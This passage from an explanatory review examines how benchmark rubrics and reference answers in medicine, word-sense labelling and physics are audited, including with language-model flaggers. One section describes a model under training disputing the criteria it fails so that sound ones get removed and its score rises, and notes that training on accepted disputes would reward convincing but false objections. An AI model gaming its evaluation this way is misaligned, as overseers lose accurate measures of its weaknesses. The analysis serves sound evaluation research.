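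The exam's organisers replied in a revised version of their paper, which *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes. They commissioned a new review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disagreed on about 18%. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question with at least one dissenting expert, a rule they describe as close to FutureHouse's. Part of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore exist because the two reviews required different amounts of dissent to flag a question.

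But expert disagreement doesn't measure conflict with the literature, since a panel can agree on an answer that the literature contradicts or split over one that it supports. The organisers add that similar levels of disagreement occur in other expert-level tests, and that physicians often disagree on complex health topics. This is a weak defence because the exam's instructions to reviewers required "an objectively correct, univocal answer", and a question that divides competent specialists doesn't meet that standard even if its reference answer is right.

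### Attaching the evidence when writing the criterion

An auditor who looks for the evidence behind a finished rubric has to guess which source its author had in mind. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, avoid this by recording the source as they write. They say that creators of medical tests seldom link criteria to the evidence that justifies them, so nobody can audit the scores. Their test, Med Evidence Bench, has 1,536 questions and cases in Chinese, with 6,411 criteria. Each criterion that makes a medical claim links to the exact passage that supports it. The record also gives the document's version, year and region, the patients it covers and the certainty of its evidence, where these apply.

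Of the fourteen clinicians, two defined the scope, seven wrote criteria, three verified the evidence, and two adjudicated disputes, so authors did not certify their own sources. All the physicians declared any ties to the organisations that write guidelines, and anyone with a direct conflict of interest over a criterion took no part in its final adjudication.

A language-model agent helped the three verifiers by searching a fixed collection of about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, standards and textbooks. The collection excluded unvetted web pages, which could also keep out material like the misleading pharmacy slide. The agent then marked each criterion as "verified", "insufficient evidence" or "applicability mismatch". Physicians reviewed every finding and resubmitted revised criteria until each had a complete chain of evidence.

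An applicability mismatch occurs when a cited passage is genuine but concerns other patients. Kaul and Khurshid give an example from OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' questions from medical literature. It recommended a statin for a 37-year-old man and cited a 2018 American cholesterol guideline, but the part it relied on applies only from age 40. A check that only compared the quotation with the guideline would miss this. Zhao and colleagues therefore had the reviewers consider the patient's age, symptoms, other illnesses and medicines, as well as the sample type, units and threshold for each test.

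They also matched the wording of each criterion to the strength of the evidence. A guideline that calls a result "suggestive of" a disease does not support a criterion that calls it "diagnostic of" the disease. An auditor who checks only that both texts mention the same disease and test would probably mark the criterion as supported.

This is the most thorough grounding procedure in these studies, but its effectiveness is hard to judge because Zhao and colleagues do not report how many criteria the audit changed or removed. The agent and the program that grades replies also run on the same language model, gpt-oss-120b. If that model misreads a type of passage, it could approve a bad criterion and then grade replies by it. The physicians' review is the main safeguard against this.

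Good evidence for a claim does not guarantee a good criterion either. Many criteria in Med Evidence Bench require the reply to state the applicable rule and name a source for it, most often a Chinese guideline or consensus statement, but the prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. On the cases built from real laboratory reports, the ten models earned on average 16.5% of the points for matching evidence in this way and 36.6% of the points for applying it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a reply could reach the right conclusion and still lose points for not naming a source. They defend the requirement on the grounds that a named source lets a clinician check the advice, which is reasonable if the user knows that the test expects one.

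*GAPS* starts with guidelines and generates criteria from them. It describes hand-written rubrics, including HealthBench's, as subjective and difficult to scale. Its agent turns each question into a search that specifies the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. The agent then retrieves evidence, writes an answer and extracts criteria with citations. A preview built around an American lung cancer guideline has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria.

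Requiring evidence makes it harder to write an unsupported criterion, but it also restricts which questions the test can include. The system discards patient cases unless the evidence at least partly supports a decision. Only 7 of the 92 questions require reasoning where the evidence is sparse or conflicting. Physicians deal with such cases too, and perhaps only an expert can write criteria for them.

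### When the source is silent

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) suggests that deleting the 67 HealthBench Professional criteria that the guidelines did not address would be a mistake. It audited claims written by AI research systems, and a first check with a limited search left 198 of them unverifiable. A stronger model with web access then found support for 135 of these and concluded that 35 had drifted from the evidence, while 28 remained unverifiable. So about two-thirds of the claims that had seemed unsupported needed only a longer search. These numbers are approximate, because people who reviewed 20 selected records kept the model's label for 14.

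The same result is a reason not to ignore absent claims. If the proportion were the same for the 67 criteria as for those 198 claims, about 12 would turn out to conflict with the evidence. The proportion may well be different for physicians' criteria, but a second search costs little compared with paying for a specialist's time.

Checking an answer against a drug label can produce a false contradiction when the label doesn't address the question. Kaul and Khurshid tested the automated checks used to verify answers in RxQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about medicines. These checks give a language model the official label and ask it whether an answer is correct. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a question from a published case of a woman admitted to hospital nine times in a year for pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). She carried a variant of a gene linked to cystic fibrosis, and the cystic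 fibrosis drug ivacaftor resolved her pancreatitis. They set the correct answer as "effective, with low certainty".

The checks approved a different answer, "ineffective". The label did not list the woman's variant among those that respond to the drug, and Google's Gemini model treated the omission as evidence that the drug would not work. When the researchers attached the published case, Gemini chose the correct answer. It also correctly rejected the drug for an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol. The model could reason about the evidence, but the label was the wrong standard. Labels describe approved uses, and in some fields 30% to 80% of prescriptions are for other uses.

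One recovered patient is weak evidence, and Kaul and Khurshid concede that their examples involve real scientific uncertainty. In the actual RxQA project, pharmacists also reviewed the questions and might have caught this one. Even so, a cautious auditor would have classified the claim as absent from the label and checked other sources.

### Old guidelines, foreign guidelines and unusual patients

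Guidelines are broader than drug labels, but committees often take years to write them and update them infrequently. The 2018 cholesterol guideline that OpenEvidence cited focuses on the cholesterol carried by LDL particles. A blood test for apolipoprotein B counts the harmful particles more directly, and many researchers now prefer it. A 2021 guideline gives the two measures equal standing, and a 2024 statement from the American National Lipid Association supports apolipoprotein B as a primary measure. A criterion that rewards a reply for relying on apolipoprotein B might therefore look unsupported in 2018 and well supported a few years later.

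If the record for each criterion includes the version of its source, then when a new edition appears, an auditor can list the criteria that depend on the old one and recheck only those. Without such links, someone would have to search the whole collection for affected criteria. Zhao and colleagues designed their records for this purpose but have not yet tested them on successive editions.

Sources also differ by country. The evidence for Med Evidence Bench is mostly Chinese, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a reply based on equivalent international guidance may not receive credit. When current guidelines conflicted, the team compared the patients and conditions each covered and asked independent experts to resolve any remaining ambiguity. An auditor who consults only one country's guideline may reject a criterion that is correct elsewhere or mistake a local criterion for a universal one.

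Other conflicts arise because guidelines describe typical patients. Kaul and Khurshid discuss an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, swollen feet and low potassium who was not taking her medicines reliably. She was taking diltiazem, which can cause swelling, and furosemide to treat it, which was lowering her potassium. Her physician replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, which treated both the heart condition and the swelling. OpenEvidence, which described its plan as guideline-directed, recommended more furosemide. A criterion that rewarded the higher dose could cite a real guideline passage and still be wrong for this woman.

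Similarly, in American malpractice law, following a guideline can help a physician defend against a claim, but departing from one does not by itself show malpractice. An expert who adjudicates a contradicted criterion should therefore ask its author why it departs from the guideline. The author may have relied on an old textbook, or on a detail of the case that the guideline does not cover.

### Criteria that no source can settle

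Some criteria make no factual claim. In HealthBench Professional, 150 of the 1,135 criteria (13%) concern formatting, asking for context and similar matters. Kaul and Khurshid accept that people are the final judges of empathy, social norms and ethics. An auditor could look for a communication guideline on some of these points, but a second physician's opinion would usually be more useful.

Many clinical criteria also contain a judgment that grounding does not check. A guideline can confirm that the haemophilia patient needs urgent help, but it is unlikely to specify which sentence of a reply should contain that advice or whether the advice deserves 10 points instead of 6. An auditor who marks the whole criterion as supported because its medical claim is correct will also approve any error in the required placement or the points.

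Kaul and Khurshid have a deeper objection to using guidelines as the standard, although they did so in their own study. Guidelines are consensus statements, so their recommendations include their authors' opinions. A guideline committee can share a misconception, just as a panel of reviewers can, and thousands of physicians may then learn it from the guideline. Kaul and Khurshid would prefer to test medical AI against real patients' outcomes, above all in randomized trials.

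Few evaluations meet that standard. Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 published evaluations of language models that nominally concerned treatment, and about 89% relied on guidelines or human opinion. From a wider set of 4,609 evaluations, they identified only 16 reusable tests of treatment that used real outcomes. They acknowledge that trials have limits too, because trials measure average effects and often exclude the kinds of patients physicians see. Some criteria will never be tested in a trial. No researcher would randomly assign people with severe chest pain to call an ambulance or stay at home, so an auditor checking the advice to call an ambulance has to rely on guidelines and the experts who write them.

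## Can language models flag wrong criteria for experts to check?

A language model can read every criterion in a large collection, so experts need to check only the flagged ones. Researchers have used models in two ways. In the objection design, the model reads a criterion and looks for something wrong with it. In blind recomputation, the model works out its own answer without seeing the criterion, and the auditor flags any criterion that conflicts with the model's answer.

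Suppose a criterion gives points for advising 500 mg of a drug. In the objection design, the model receives the 500 mg figure and accepts or rejects it. In blind recomputation, it receives only the patient's details and names a dose. If it answers 250 mg, the criterion goes to an expert.

A model can critique any criterion, even an unfinished sentence, and give a reason that the expert can check. But if the criterion states a dose, reading it may influence the model's verdict, as a colleague's answer can anchor a human reviewer. Blind recomputation, in which the model works out the answer without seeing the criterion, removes that influence. However, it needs a question with a definite answer, so it can't test "uses plain language". It also suits criteria that reward mentioning something poorly, because a model might leave follow-up advice out of its own answer but still agree, if asked,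 that a good reply should include it.

### Two audits of the same medical labels

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, used both designs to audit MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical scores from patient notes. Language models helped produce the benchmark's reference answers. GPT-3.5 matched each note to a suitable score, GPT-4 extracted the values needed, and the benchmark's creators wrote scripts to calculate the score from those values. The error rate in answers produced this way is weak evidence of how often physicians write wrong criteria, but the audit is a good test of the two designs.

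One of these scores, LACE, estimates the risk of death or an unplanned return to hospital after discharge. In Ye and colleagues' example, a four-day stay adds 4 points, an emergency admission 3, the patient's other illnesses 2 and two recent emergency visits 2, for a total of 11. A label can be wrong because GPT-4 misread a value, the script applied the wrong rule, or the score doesn't suit the patient. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin and extracted a physiologically impossible value. One script counted part of a coma score twice. Another label was based on a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

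For the objection design, the team gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the note, the question, the label, the extracted values and an explanation of the calculation. They let the model search the web for the scoring rule and told it to flag only truly problematic cases. They ran it five times on each of the 1,047 test items and treated a label as a likely error if the model rejected it in at least four runs. This flagged 279 labels (26.6%). A physician read the model's critiques of seven flagged labels from his own field and agreed with all seven.

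For blind recomputation, the same model received only the note and the question. It could search the web, run code, and answer "unknown" if the note lacked something it needed. A new label usually required four matching answers out of five, although three were enough if one of the others came close. This produced new labels for 887 items. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, the margin the test allows, and another 66 were "unknown". In total, 286 labels were in doubt, or 27.3% of the test.

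Ye and colleagues treat the similar totals as a sanity check on the error rate. This support is weak because both designs used the same model and could have flagged partly different labels. Ye and colleagues also call 27.3% a minimum, since the 160 items without a new label are probably difficult ones that contain further errors, but the figure is a minimum only if nearly all the flags are right.

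Three physicians then reviewed 50 flagged cases in which the original and new labels disagreed strongly. Each case had one reviewer, who in most cases calculated the score without seeing either label. The physician's answer matched the new label in 37 cases (74%) and the original in 10 (20%).

The physicians therefore disagreed with the original label in 40 of the 50 cases, a precision of about 80% for the flags. If that rate held for all 286 flags, about 229 labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test. Precision may be lower among the other flags, because the 50 cases had unusually large disagreements. Any errors among the 160 unresolved items would raise the total.

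The new labels also did not match the physician's judgment in 13 of the 50 cases. Replacing the old labels automatically would have added new errors to the test, so it makes sense to treat the model's answer as a flag and let an expert decide.

Some of the disagreements had no single right answer. Many notes describe several weeks of illness without specifying which day the score should cover. Scoring rules also change. To convert a daily methadone dose above 60 mg to its morphine equivalent, older American guidance used a multiplier of 12, while the current guideline uses 4.7. The equivalent for a patient on 80 mg would be 960 mg under the old rule and 376 mg under the new one. Some state guidance still follows the old rule, so two careful physicians could give very different answers. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that ideally several physicians from different institutions would have worked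 on each case.

### What the corrected labels changed in training

Ye and colleagues also tested how label errors affect training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 questions with the same settings. One copy was rewarded for matching the original labels, the other for matching the blind recomputed ones. Both started at 28% accuracy on the 50 cases that physicians had worked out. Late in training, the copy with the original labels averaged 38.4% and the copy with the new labels 51.9%.

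The difference of 13.5 percentage points amounts to about seven of the 50 cases, which the team had picked because the labels disagreed strongly. As expected from that selection, the gap was smaller elsewhere. It was 8.7 points on the 887 items with new labels, even though using those labels as the answer key favours the copy trained on similar ones. On three other medical tests, the gap was about one point.

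Even the copy trained on the original labels improved by about ten points, so a model can still learn a lot from flawed labels. But it ended well behind the other copy, which differed only in the labels it was trained on. The experiment used one small model, and larger ones may respond differently. A single wrong criterion would also probably matter less in a rubric, because a reply can earn points on the others. In MedCalc-Bench the label is the only criterion, so a wrong label makes the entire reward wrong.

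### A model panel and labels that people wrote

A newer model may easily find errors in labels that GPT-4 helped to produce. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) audited human labels that earlier researchers had already corrected once. The task in each of the 4,917 items is to choose the dictionary sense that a word has in a given sentence. Most of the team work at Glite, a company building a dictionary for English learners.

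Eight variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 predicted a sense for each item, and the team flagged the item if at least six disagreed with the label. This form of blind recomputation flagged 363 items (7.4%). Three professional lexicographers then independently chose a sense for each flagged item, without knowing which sense was the original label or which the models had predicted. If two of them agreed on a sense, that sense became the label.

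| Outcome for the flagged items | Items | Share of 363 |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographers changed the label | 211 | 58% |
| They kept the original label | 96 | 26% |
| At least two could not choose a sense, so the item was dropped | 27 | 7% |
| All three chose differently, so the item was dropped | 29 | 8% |

Precision is 58% if only the changed labels count as errors and 74% if the dropped items count too. Some of the confirmed errors are hard to spot without expertise. One sentence describes church bells "calling the faithful to evensong". The old label gave "call" the sense it has in "call a meeting". All three lexicographers chose the sense of ordering someone to come, because "the faithful" are people, not an event.

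The lexicographers never saw the other 4,554 items, so nobody knows how many of those have wrong labels. If the threshold for flagging had been one objection lower, the team would have sent the lexicographers 59 more. The panel raised at least one objection to 867 items, and the lexicographers did not review 504 of them.

Philippov and colleagues also had frontier models relabel a standard training collection, then retrained three older word-sense systems on the new labels without changing their design. The systems improved by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. If the new labels had only reproduced the quirks of language models, they should not have helped the older systems match labels that people had assigned.

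### What a model missed in physicians' rubrics

In both audits, each question had a single answer to check. A rubric is harder to check because some defects appear only when a reader compares several criteria. The Japanese adaptation of HealthBench is useful because Hisada and colleagues recorded both what the model flagged and what physicians changed.

Before the physicians began, GPT-5.5 sorted the rubrics into three groups: usable as translated, in need of minor edits, and in need of major edits. It agreed with the specialist on only 33 of 79 rubrics. Two physicians agreed on 43 of 80, so the task was hard for people too. The team concluded that it could not use these ratings to predict which cases needed work, and had physicians review every case in full. Sending experts only the model's "major edits" group would have saved time but missed an unknown number of defects. Most of those edits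 concerned Japanese practice, so this is only indirect evidence about finding criteria that are wrong.

Later, while adapting the rubrics, the model could mark cases for human review. It marked five, and a physician then revised or deleted the criterion in four of them. The marked cases include the contradictory advice about splitting sertraline doses, a reversed sign on a criterion about the herbal migraine mix, and the unfinished sentence about technical terms. These flags were good, but the physicians found much more. They removed redundant criteria, split compound ones and adjusted points to reflect clinical priorities. According to the account of the air-ambulance criterion, which penalized good first-aid advice, a reviewing physician pointed out the reversed sign.

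This was not a fair test of how well a model can audit, because the prompt asked the model to adapt the rubrics to Japan and forbade it to change points or to delete, merge or split criteria. The prompt did tell the model to request human review if such a change seemed necessary, so it could have reported redundancy, but it seldom did. When the model made substantive changes, the criterion was typically 15% longer than the translation, because the model tended to elaborate on clinical conditions. Extra conditions can make a criterion too specific, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a model's proposed correction is better than the original.

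### Detectors for badly built rubrics

Some researchers have built model-based checks for rubrics themselves. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) first developed a list of eight ways a rubric can fail. Three experts wrote critiques of rubrics from five collections, two written by people and three generated automatically. They sorted the critiques into types and revised the list over four rounds, covering 85 rubrics, until no new types appeared. Most of the team work at Snorkel AI, a data company.

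They then asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to find the same defects in 50 other rubrics, and compared the results with human annotations. They measured success with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. But when a defect is common, a detector can get a high F1 by flagging every rubric, because its recall is then perfect and its precision equals the share of rubrics with the defect. The last column below gives this baseline F1, estimated from the defect rates that Qi and colleagues report for human-written and generated rubrics.

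| Failure mode | What is wrong with the rubric | Best F1 by a model | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses words such as "clear" without saying what counts | 0.925 | 0.84 |
| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements together | 0.702 | 0.64 |
| Ungrounded | Asks for a factual check but supplies no facts or source | 0.651 | 0.62 |
| Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong goal, assumes something incorrect or is too strict | 0.778 | 0.54 |
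| Missing criteria | Leaves out something the task asks for | 0.706 | 0.58 |
| Hackable | Lets a poor reply earn a top score easily | 0.000 | 0.15 |
| Low signal | Gives good and bad replies similar scores | 0.667 | 0.49 |
| Redundant criteria | Rewards or penalizes the same thing twice | 0.643 | 0.39 |

The abstract gives the best result as 0.925 F1, but the list of contributions in the same version gives 0.86. The detailed results support 0.925, which comes from a majority vote of five runs of Gemini 3 Pro. They also include 0.861 for a single run of GPT-5.2 on the same defect, so the 0.86 may be left over from an earlier draft.

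Both numbers overstate how well the detectors work. Subjective wording is so common that flagging every rubric for it would score about 0.84. The models did much better than the baseline on misaligned or rigid rubrics, which is encouraging because that defect affected 63% of the human-written rubrics and only 20% of the generated ones. They barely beat the baseline on ungrounded rubrics, and neither model correctly identified any hackable ones. For detectors with an adjustable cut-off, Qi and colleagues chose the value that gave the best F1 on the same 50 rubrics, which also inflates the results.

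These detectors mostly test a rubric's form. A criterion that rewards "50 mg" when the safe dose is 5 mg is wrong, but it is still specific, atomic and easy to grade. The check for ungrounded criteria tests whether the rubric supplies enough information to verify a claim, not whether the claim is true. The check for misaligned or rigid rubrics comes closest to testing truth because it covers incorrect assumptions, but it also covers requirements that are merely too narrow. Its F1 is therefore not a success rate for finding medical errors.

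Aich and colleagues planted known defects in expert-written rubrics. A strong language model asked to name the planted defect was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When they moved points to less important criteria without changing the wording, 16 of their 17 automatic signals did not respond. An audit based only on the text of the criteria will therefore tend to miss errors in their weights.

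In at least one large project, experts seem to have needed more help with form than with facts. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft test of how well AI systems understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Its harder part has 120 questions and 5,414 criteria, called assertions. Domain experts wrote and reviewed them, and each question's reviewer had written neither its prompt nor its rubric. The team found that people reliably produced correct answers but needed several attempts to break them into single, unambiguous claims. The recurring defects were structural faults and assertions that were duplicate, compound, ambiguous or too broad, or that only restated the prompt.

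Shaik and colleagues built the easier part, 902 questions about the contents of files, by having a language model propose questions that people then selected and edited. Automatic filters checked that each question had a basis in the file. Two annotators then reviewed each item, and a third settled their disagreements. This process checks the criteria before the test is used. During grading, three models from different companies vote on whether a reply states each assertion, but they never see the original file. If an assertion is false, even a unanimous panel will mark correct replies as wrong, so the test depends on the earlier review to catch the error.

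### Mistakes that models share

The MedCalc-Bench team ran five copies of one model with one prompt. Voting among copies removes random errors, but Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it can't correct the error when the model consistently misreads a scoring rule.

A strict voting rule can discard the few correct objections the model raises. If each run rejects a certain kind of wrong label 80% of the time, at least four of five runs will reject it 74% of the time. But if the model has learned the same mistake as the label's author, and each run rejects the label only 5% of the time, the chance that four or more runs reject it is about 3 in 100,000. Requiring only one objection would raise that chance to 23%, but the audit would also flag many more sound labels.

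Blind recomputation doesn't solve this problem. A model that has learned an outdated dose will give that dose whether or not it sees the criterion, and the match will look like independent confirmation. Web search helps only if it leads to a better source. Several AI research tools repeated the one-hour limit for opened ampules after finding the same misleading slide.

Using models from different companies is the obvious remedy, and some evidence supports it. In tests by Qi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 noticed missing criteria better than Gemini 3 Pro (F1 of 0.706 against 0.483 after majority voting), while Gemini was better at spotting ungrounded criteria (0.651 against 0.529). An auditor who used both would probably find more defects than with either alone. But these results concern the form of rubrics and don't measure how often different models repeat the same false medical claim.

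The word-sense study suggests that it is safer to let any one model family raise a flag, and have experts deal with the extra false alarms, than to require different models to agree. Philippov and colleagues print five corrections on which all three lexicographers agreed. GPT-5.5 had the corrected sense in all five, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 kept the old label in two of them, for the words "inherent" and "however". An auditor who required all three models to object would have missed both errors. The team chose the examples to illustrate kinds of error, so they don't show how often one model is right when two from other companies accept a mistake.

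### Objections that sound right but are false

A model can also write a convincing objection to a sound criterion. The seven critiques that a physician endorsed in the MedCalc-Bench audit can't show how often this happens, because he read the model's arguments before judging them and because seven cases are too few. Even if only 80% of flags were correct, a random sample of seven would contain no false alarms about one time in five.

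The 50 later cases are better evidence because the physicians mostly worked out their own answers first. In ten of them, the physician's answer matched the original label, although at least three of the five model runs had supported a different answer. Blind recomputation is less likely to sway the expert because the model gives an answer without arguing for it, and the expert can calculate the score before comparing it with the model's.

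Philippov and colleagues also hid the models' arguments from the lexicographers reviewing the flagged items, but the screen highlighted the senses that earlier annotators or the models had identified as plausible. The team instructed the lexicographers not to treat a highlight as a hint. They kept the original label for about a quarter of the flagged items, so they weren't automatically accepting the models' flags. The highlights may still have influenced some of their choices, which the team lists as a limitation.

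Another remedy is to require the model to support each objection with a quoted passage. Both MedCalc-Bench designs allowed web search, so comparing them doesn't show how much search or citation helped. Citations can also mislead. Gemini rejected a drug because its official label did not list the patient's gene variant, even though the drug had worked.

Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 cite Japanese sources for its proposed changes, but their reviewers still found five criteria that kept foreign assumptions. Each used a Japanese term that made it look properly adapted. One named an institution that exists in Japan but does not offer the service in question, so an expert who checked only that the institution was real would have passed it.

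### When a model disputes the criteria it fails

The model in training, the policy, could audit the criteria because it has already tried every task and can explain why a criterion might be unfair. But if experts consult the policy and remove a criterion whenever they find its objection convincing, the policy's score rises whether or not the criterion was wrong.

Suppose the policy fails 100 criteria, of which 10 are wrong and 90 are sound, and it disputes all of them. Adjudicators uphold 9 of the 10 valid objections and mistakenly accept 10% of the invalid ones, so they remove 9 wrong criteria and 9 sound ones. Without those sound criteria, the rubric no longer measures some of the policy's weaknesses. A different model might dispute 9 of the wrong criteria and only 9 of the sound ones. The same adjudicators would then remove about 8 wrong criteria and 1 sound one.

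The problem would be worse if the developer trained the policy on accepted disputes. Training would then reward any objection that convinces adjudicators, whether or not it is true.

A policy that disputes only the criteria it fails also misses some wrong ones. If a criterion rewards an outdated treatment that the policy has learned to recommend, the policy meets the criterion and never disputes it. Auditors should especially want to find these errors because they have already affected the policy's behaviour.

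Blind recomputation doesn't protect the audit if the policy does it. The policy's blind answer will usually resemble the reply it gave in training, so it will disagree with roughly the same criteria that it failed. Another model has to do the recomputing, preferably one from a different family, and the audit should include criteria that the policy meets. In their training experiment, Ye and colleagues used Gemini to produce the new labels and trained Qwen on them, so Qwen had no influence over the labels.

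In the word-sense study, GPT-5.5 decided which labels the lexicographers would review, and the corrected test then ranked GPT-5.5 against other models. Philippov and colleagues point out that every correction moved a label towards a sense that at least one frontier model preferred. They call this a structural tailwind for language models, and say that an audit of randomly chosen items would not have had it. To see how much it mattered, they checked whether models from families outside the panel, including one released after the flagging was finished, also scored higher on the corrected labels. They also found that the GPT family did not come first on the disputed items. That makes blatant favouritism towards GPT-5.5 unlikely, but it can't rule out an advantage that all the language models share.

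## Should experts first check the criteria that strong models fail?

A model benefits when experts remove a criterion it fails, so it shouldn't decide which criteria are wrong. But an auditor can use its failures to choose which criteria independent experts read first. A weak model's failures are probably its own errors, but a criterion is more likely to be wrong if a model that gets almost everything else right fails it. If experts have time to check only a few hundred of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, it seems sensible to start with those that the strongest available model fails.

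### How often is the criterion at fault?

The answer depends on three rates. Let e be the share of criteria that are wrong, g the rate at which the policy fails wrong criteria, and f the rate at which it fails sound ones. Wrong criteria that the policy fails then make up eg of the collection, and sound criteria that it fails make up (1 − e)f. So:

share of failures due to wrong criteria = eg ÷ (eg + (1 − e)f)

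If the auditor flags every failure, this share is the audit's precision and g is its recall. In an example with 1,000 criteria, 50 are wrong (e = 0.05) and the policy fails 80% of those (g = 0.8).

| Failure rate on sound criteria (f) | Wrong criteria failed | Sound criteria failed | Share of failures due to wrong criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40 | 380 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 40 | about 48 | 46% |
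| 0.01 | 40 | about 10 | 81% |

In this example, a stronger model fails the same 40 of the 50 wrong criteria, but experts have to read far fewer sound criteria to find them. If the policy failed wrong and sound criteria equally often, only 5% of its failures would be on wrong criteria, and checking its failures first would be no better than choosing criteria at random.

g varies a lot with the kind of error. The criterion that named only Brazil's ambulance numbers is an ideal case, because every reply failed it when Hisada and colleagues used it in Japan. Contradictions also reliably cause failures. The breastfeeding mother's rubric both rewarded and penalized advising caffeine, so every reply had to fail one of the two criteria. Outdated criteria are harder to catch, because the policy may have learned the old treatment too. A vague criterion that almost any reply meets produces no failures,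 and a wrong weight doesn't affect whether a reply meets the criterion.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

It is safer to count a failure whenever a reply loses points it could have had than whenever the verdict is "not met", because "met" is the bad verdict on a negative criterion. Ranking all criteria by how often the verdict was "not met" would put sound negative criteria near the top. The criterion that wrongly penalized advice to stay on the line with the dispatcher would be near the bottom, since good replies give that advice.

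It also makes sense to rank positive and negative criteria separately. Replies often fail a positive criterion by leaving something out, but they fail a negative criterion that describes bad advice only by giving that advice, which strong models probably do rarely. A negative criterion that half the replies fail is therefore more likely to be wrong than a positive one with the same failure rate. However, a criterion that wrongly penalizes a treatment affects scores only when a reply mentions that treatment, so the auditor needs replies from several models to notice the error.

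Grader errors limit how useful the ranking can be. If the grader wrongly marks 5% of sound criteria as failed, then f can't fall below about 0.05 however good the policy is, and precision in the example above can't exceed 46%. Counting only criteria that the policy fails on several attempts removes most random grader errors but not systematic ones, such as never recognising an equivalent way of writing an answer.

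### 250 rejected physics answers

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a strong model's failures to choose which physics questions experts would check. The audit covered questions and reference answers from four question sets, not rubrics. Specialists wrote the questions in HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and physics students proposed those in PHYBench. The other two sets, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, draw on existing exercises and exams.

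OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each question in HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one at each question in the other two sets. The tests' own graders accepted an answer to 252 of the 502 questions and rejected every answer to the other 250. Physics PhD students then reviewed the 250 rejections and labelled each as a benchmark error (a flawed question or reference answer), a grader error or a model error.

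| Question set | Questions | Rejected | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 (57%) | 95 (38%) | 12 (5%) |

Some of the benchmark errors are easy to confirm. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and offers three possible answers, but gives no distance, speed or other data. The model replied that the question couldn't be answered, and the grader marked it wrong because the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds. In an HLE-Physics question about the angles between stars, the writer derived the right formula but made a mistake in the final arithmetic, which gave a reference answer of −√2 for a ratio that can't be negative.

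Grader errors caused most of the rejections in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, where programs compare answers by fixed rules. In one PHYBench question, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grader gave no credit.

These grader errors make a big difference to the formula's result. If all 252 accepted questions were sound, the collection contained 359 sound questions, and the original graders failed the model on 107 of them, so f was about 30%. Precision still reached 57% because at least 143 of the 502 questions (28%) were flawed. In a collection where only 5% of criteria were wrong, the same f would give a precision of about 12%, assuming g = 0.8. Without the grader errors, f would be about 3%, and precision in that collection would be about 56%. An auditor should therefore regrade the failures with a better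 grader before sending any to an expert.

The count of 143 is somewhat uncertain because reviewers often disagreed. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and gave the same label to 140 of them (71%). A third review settled the other 56. In 53 of these, one student thought the question or reference answer was flawed and the other did not. The students disagreed about whether the model had made the error on only 22 questions. The finding that GPT-5.6-Sol was usually right is therefore more certain than the split between benchmark and grader errors.

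The students also read an AI-generated preliminary review of each case. This could have pushed both reviewers toward the same label, so even the 71% may overstate how often they would have agreed independently. The labels may also undercount model errors, because students recorded a benchmark error whenever the question was flawed, even if the model had also made a mistake.

After Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 flawed questions from HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score there rose from 47% to 79%. The rise doesn't confirm that the questions were flawed, since removing questions that a model fails raises its score whether or not they are flawed. If all the credit it originally earned had come from the 116 remaining questions, removing the others would have raised its score to 82% with no change to how any answer was graded. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores cover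 different sets of questions, and add that the model had solved many of the removed questions correctly.

Choosing questions by one model's failures may also favour that model. Before the audit of HLE-Physics, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0% and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3%. Afterwards, Claude Fable 5 trailed by three points. The wider gap could reflect a real difference in ability, but an auditor who wants to compare models should collect failures from all of them.

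Strong models also fail sound questions, sometimes on every attempt. One HLE-Physics question asks for the sum of three symmetry factors. In each of four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly worked out all three (48, 16 and 128) but then added their reciprocals instead. An auditor who knew only that a strong model had made the same choice four times might have suspected that the reference answer was wrong.

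### How many flawed questions did the model get right?

Ansari and colleagues did not audit the 252 accepted questions, so the recall of their filter on these four sets is unknown. However, they audited all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of condensed matter such as magnets and superconductors. Expert researchers wrote the questions and reference answers. This complete audit shows the highest recall the filter could have had.

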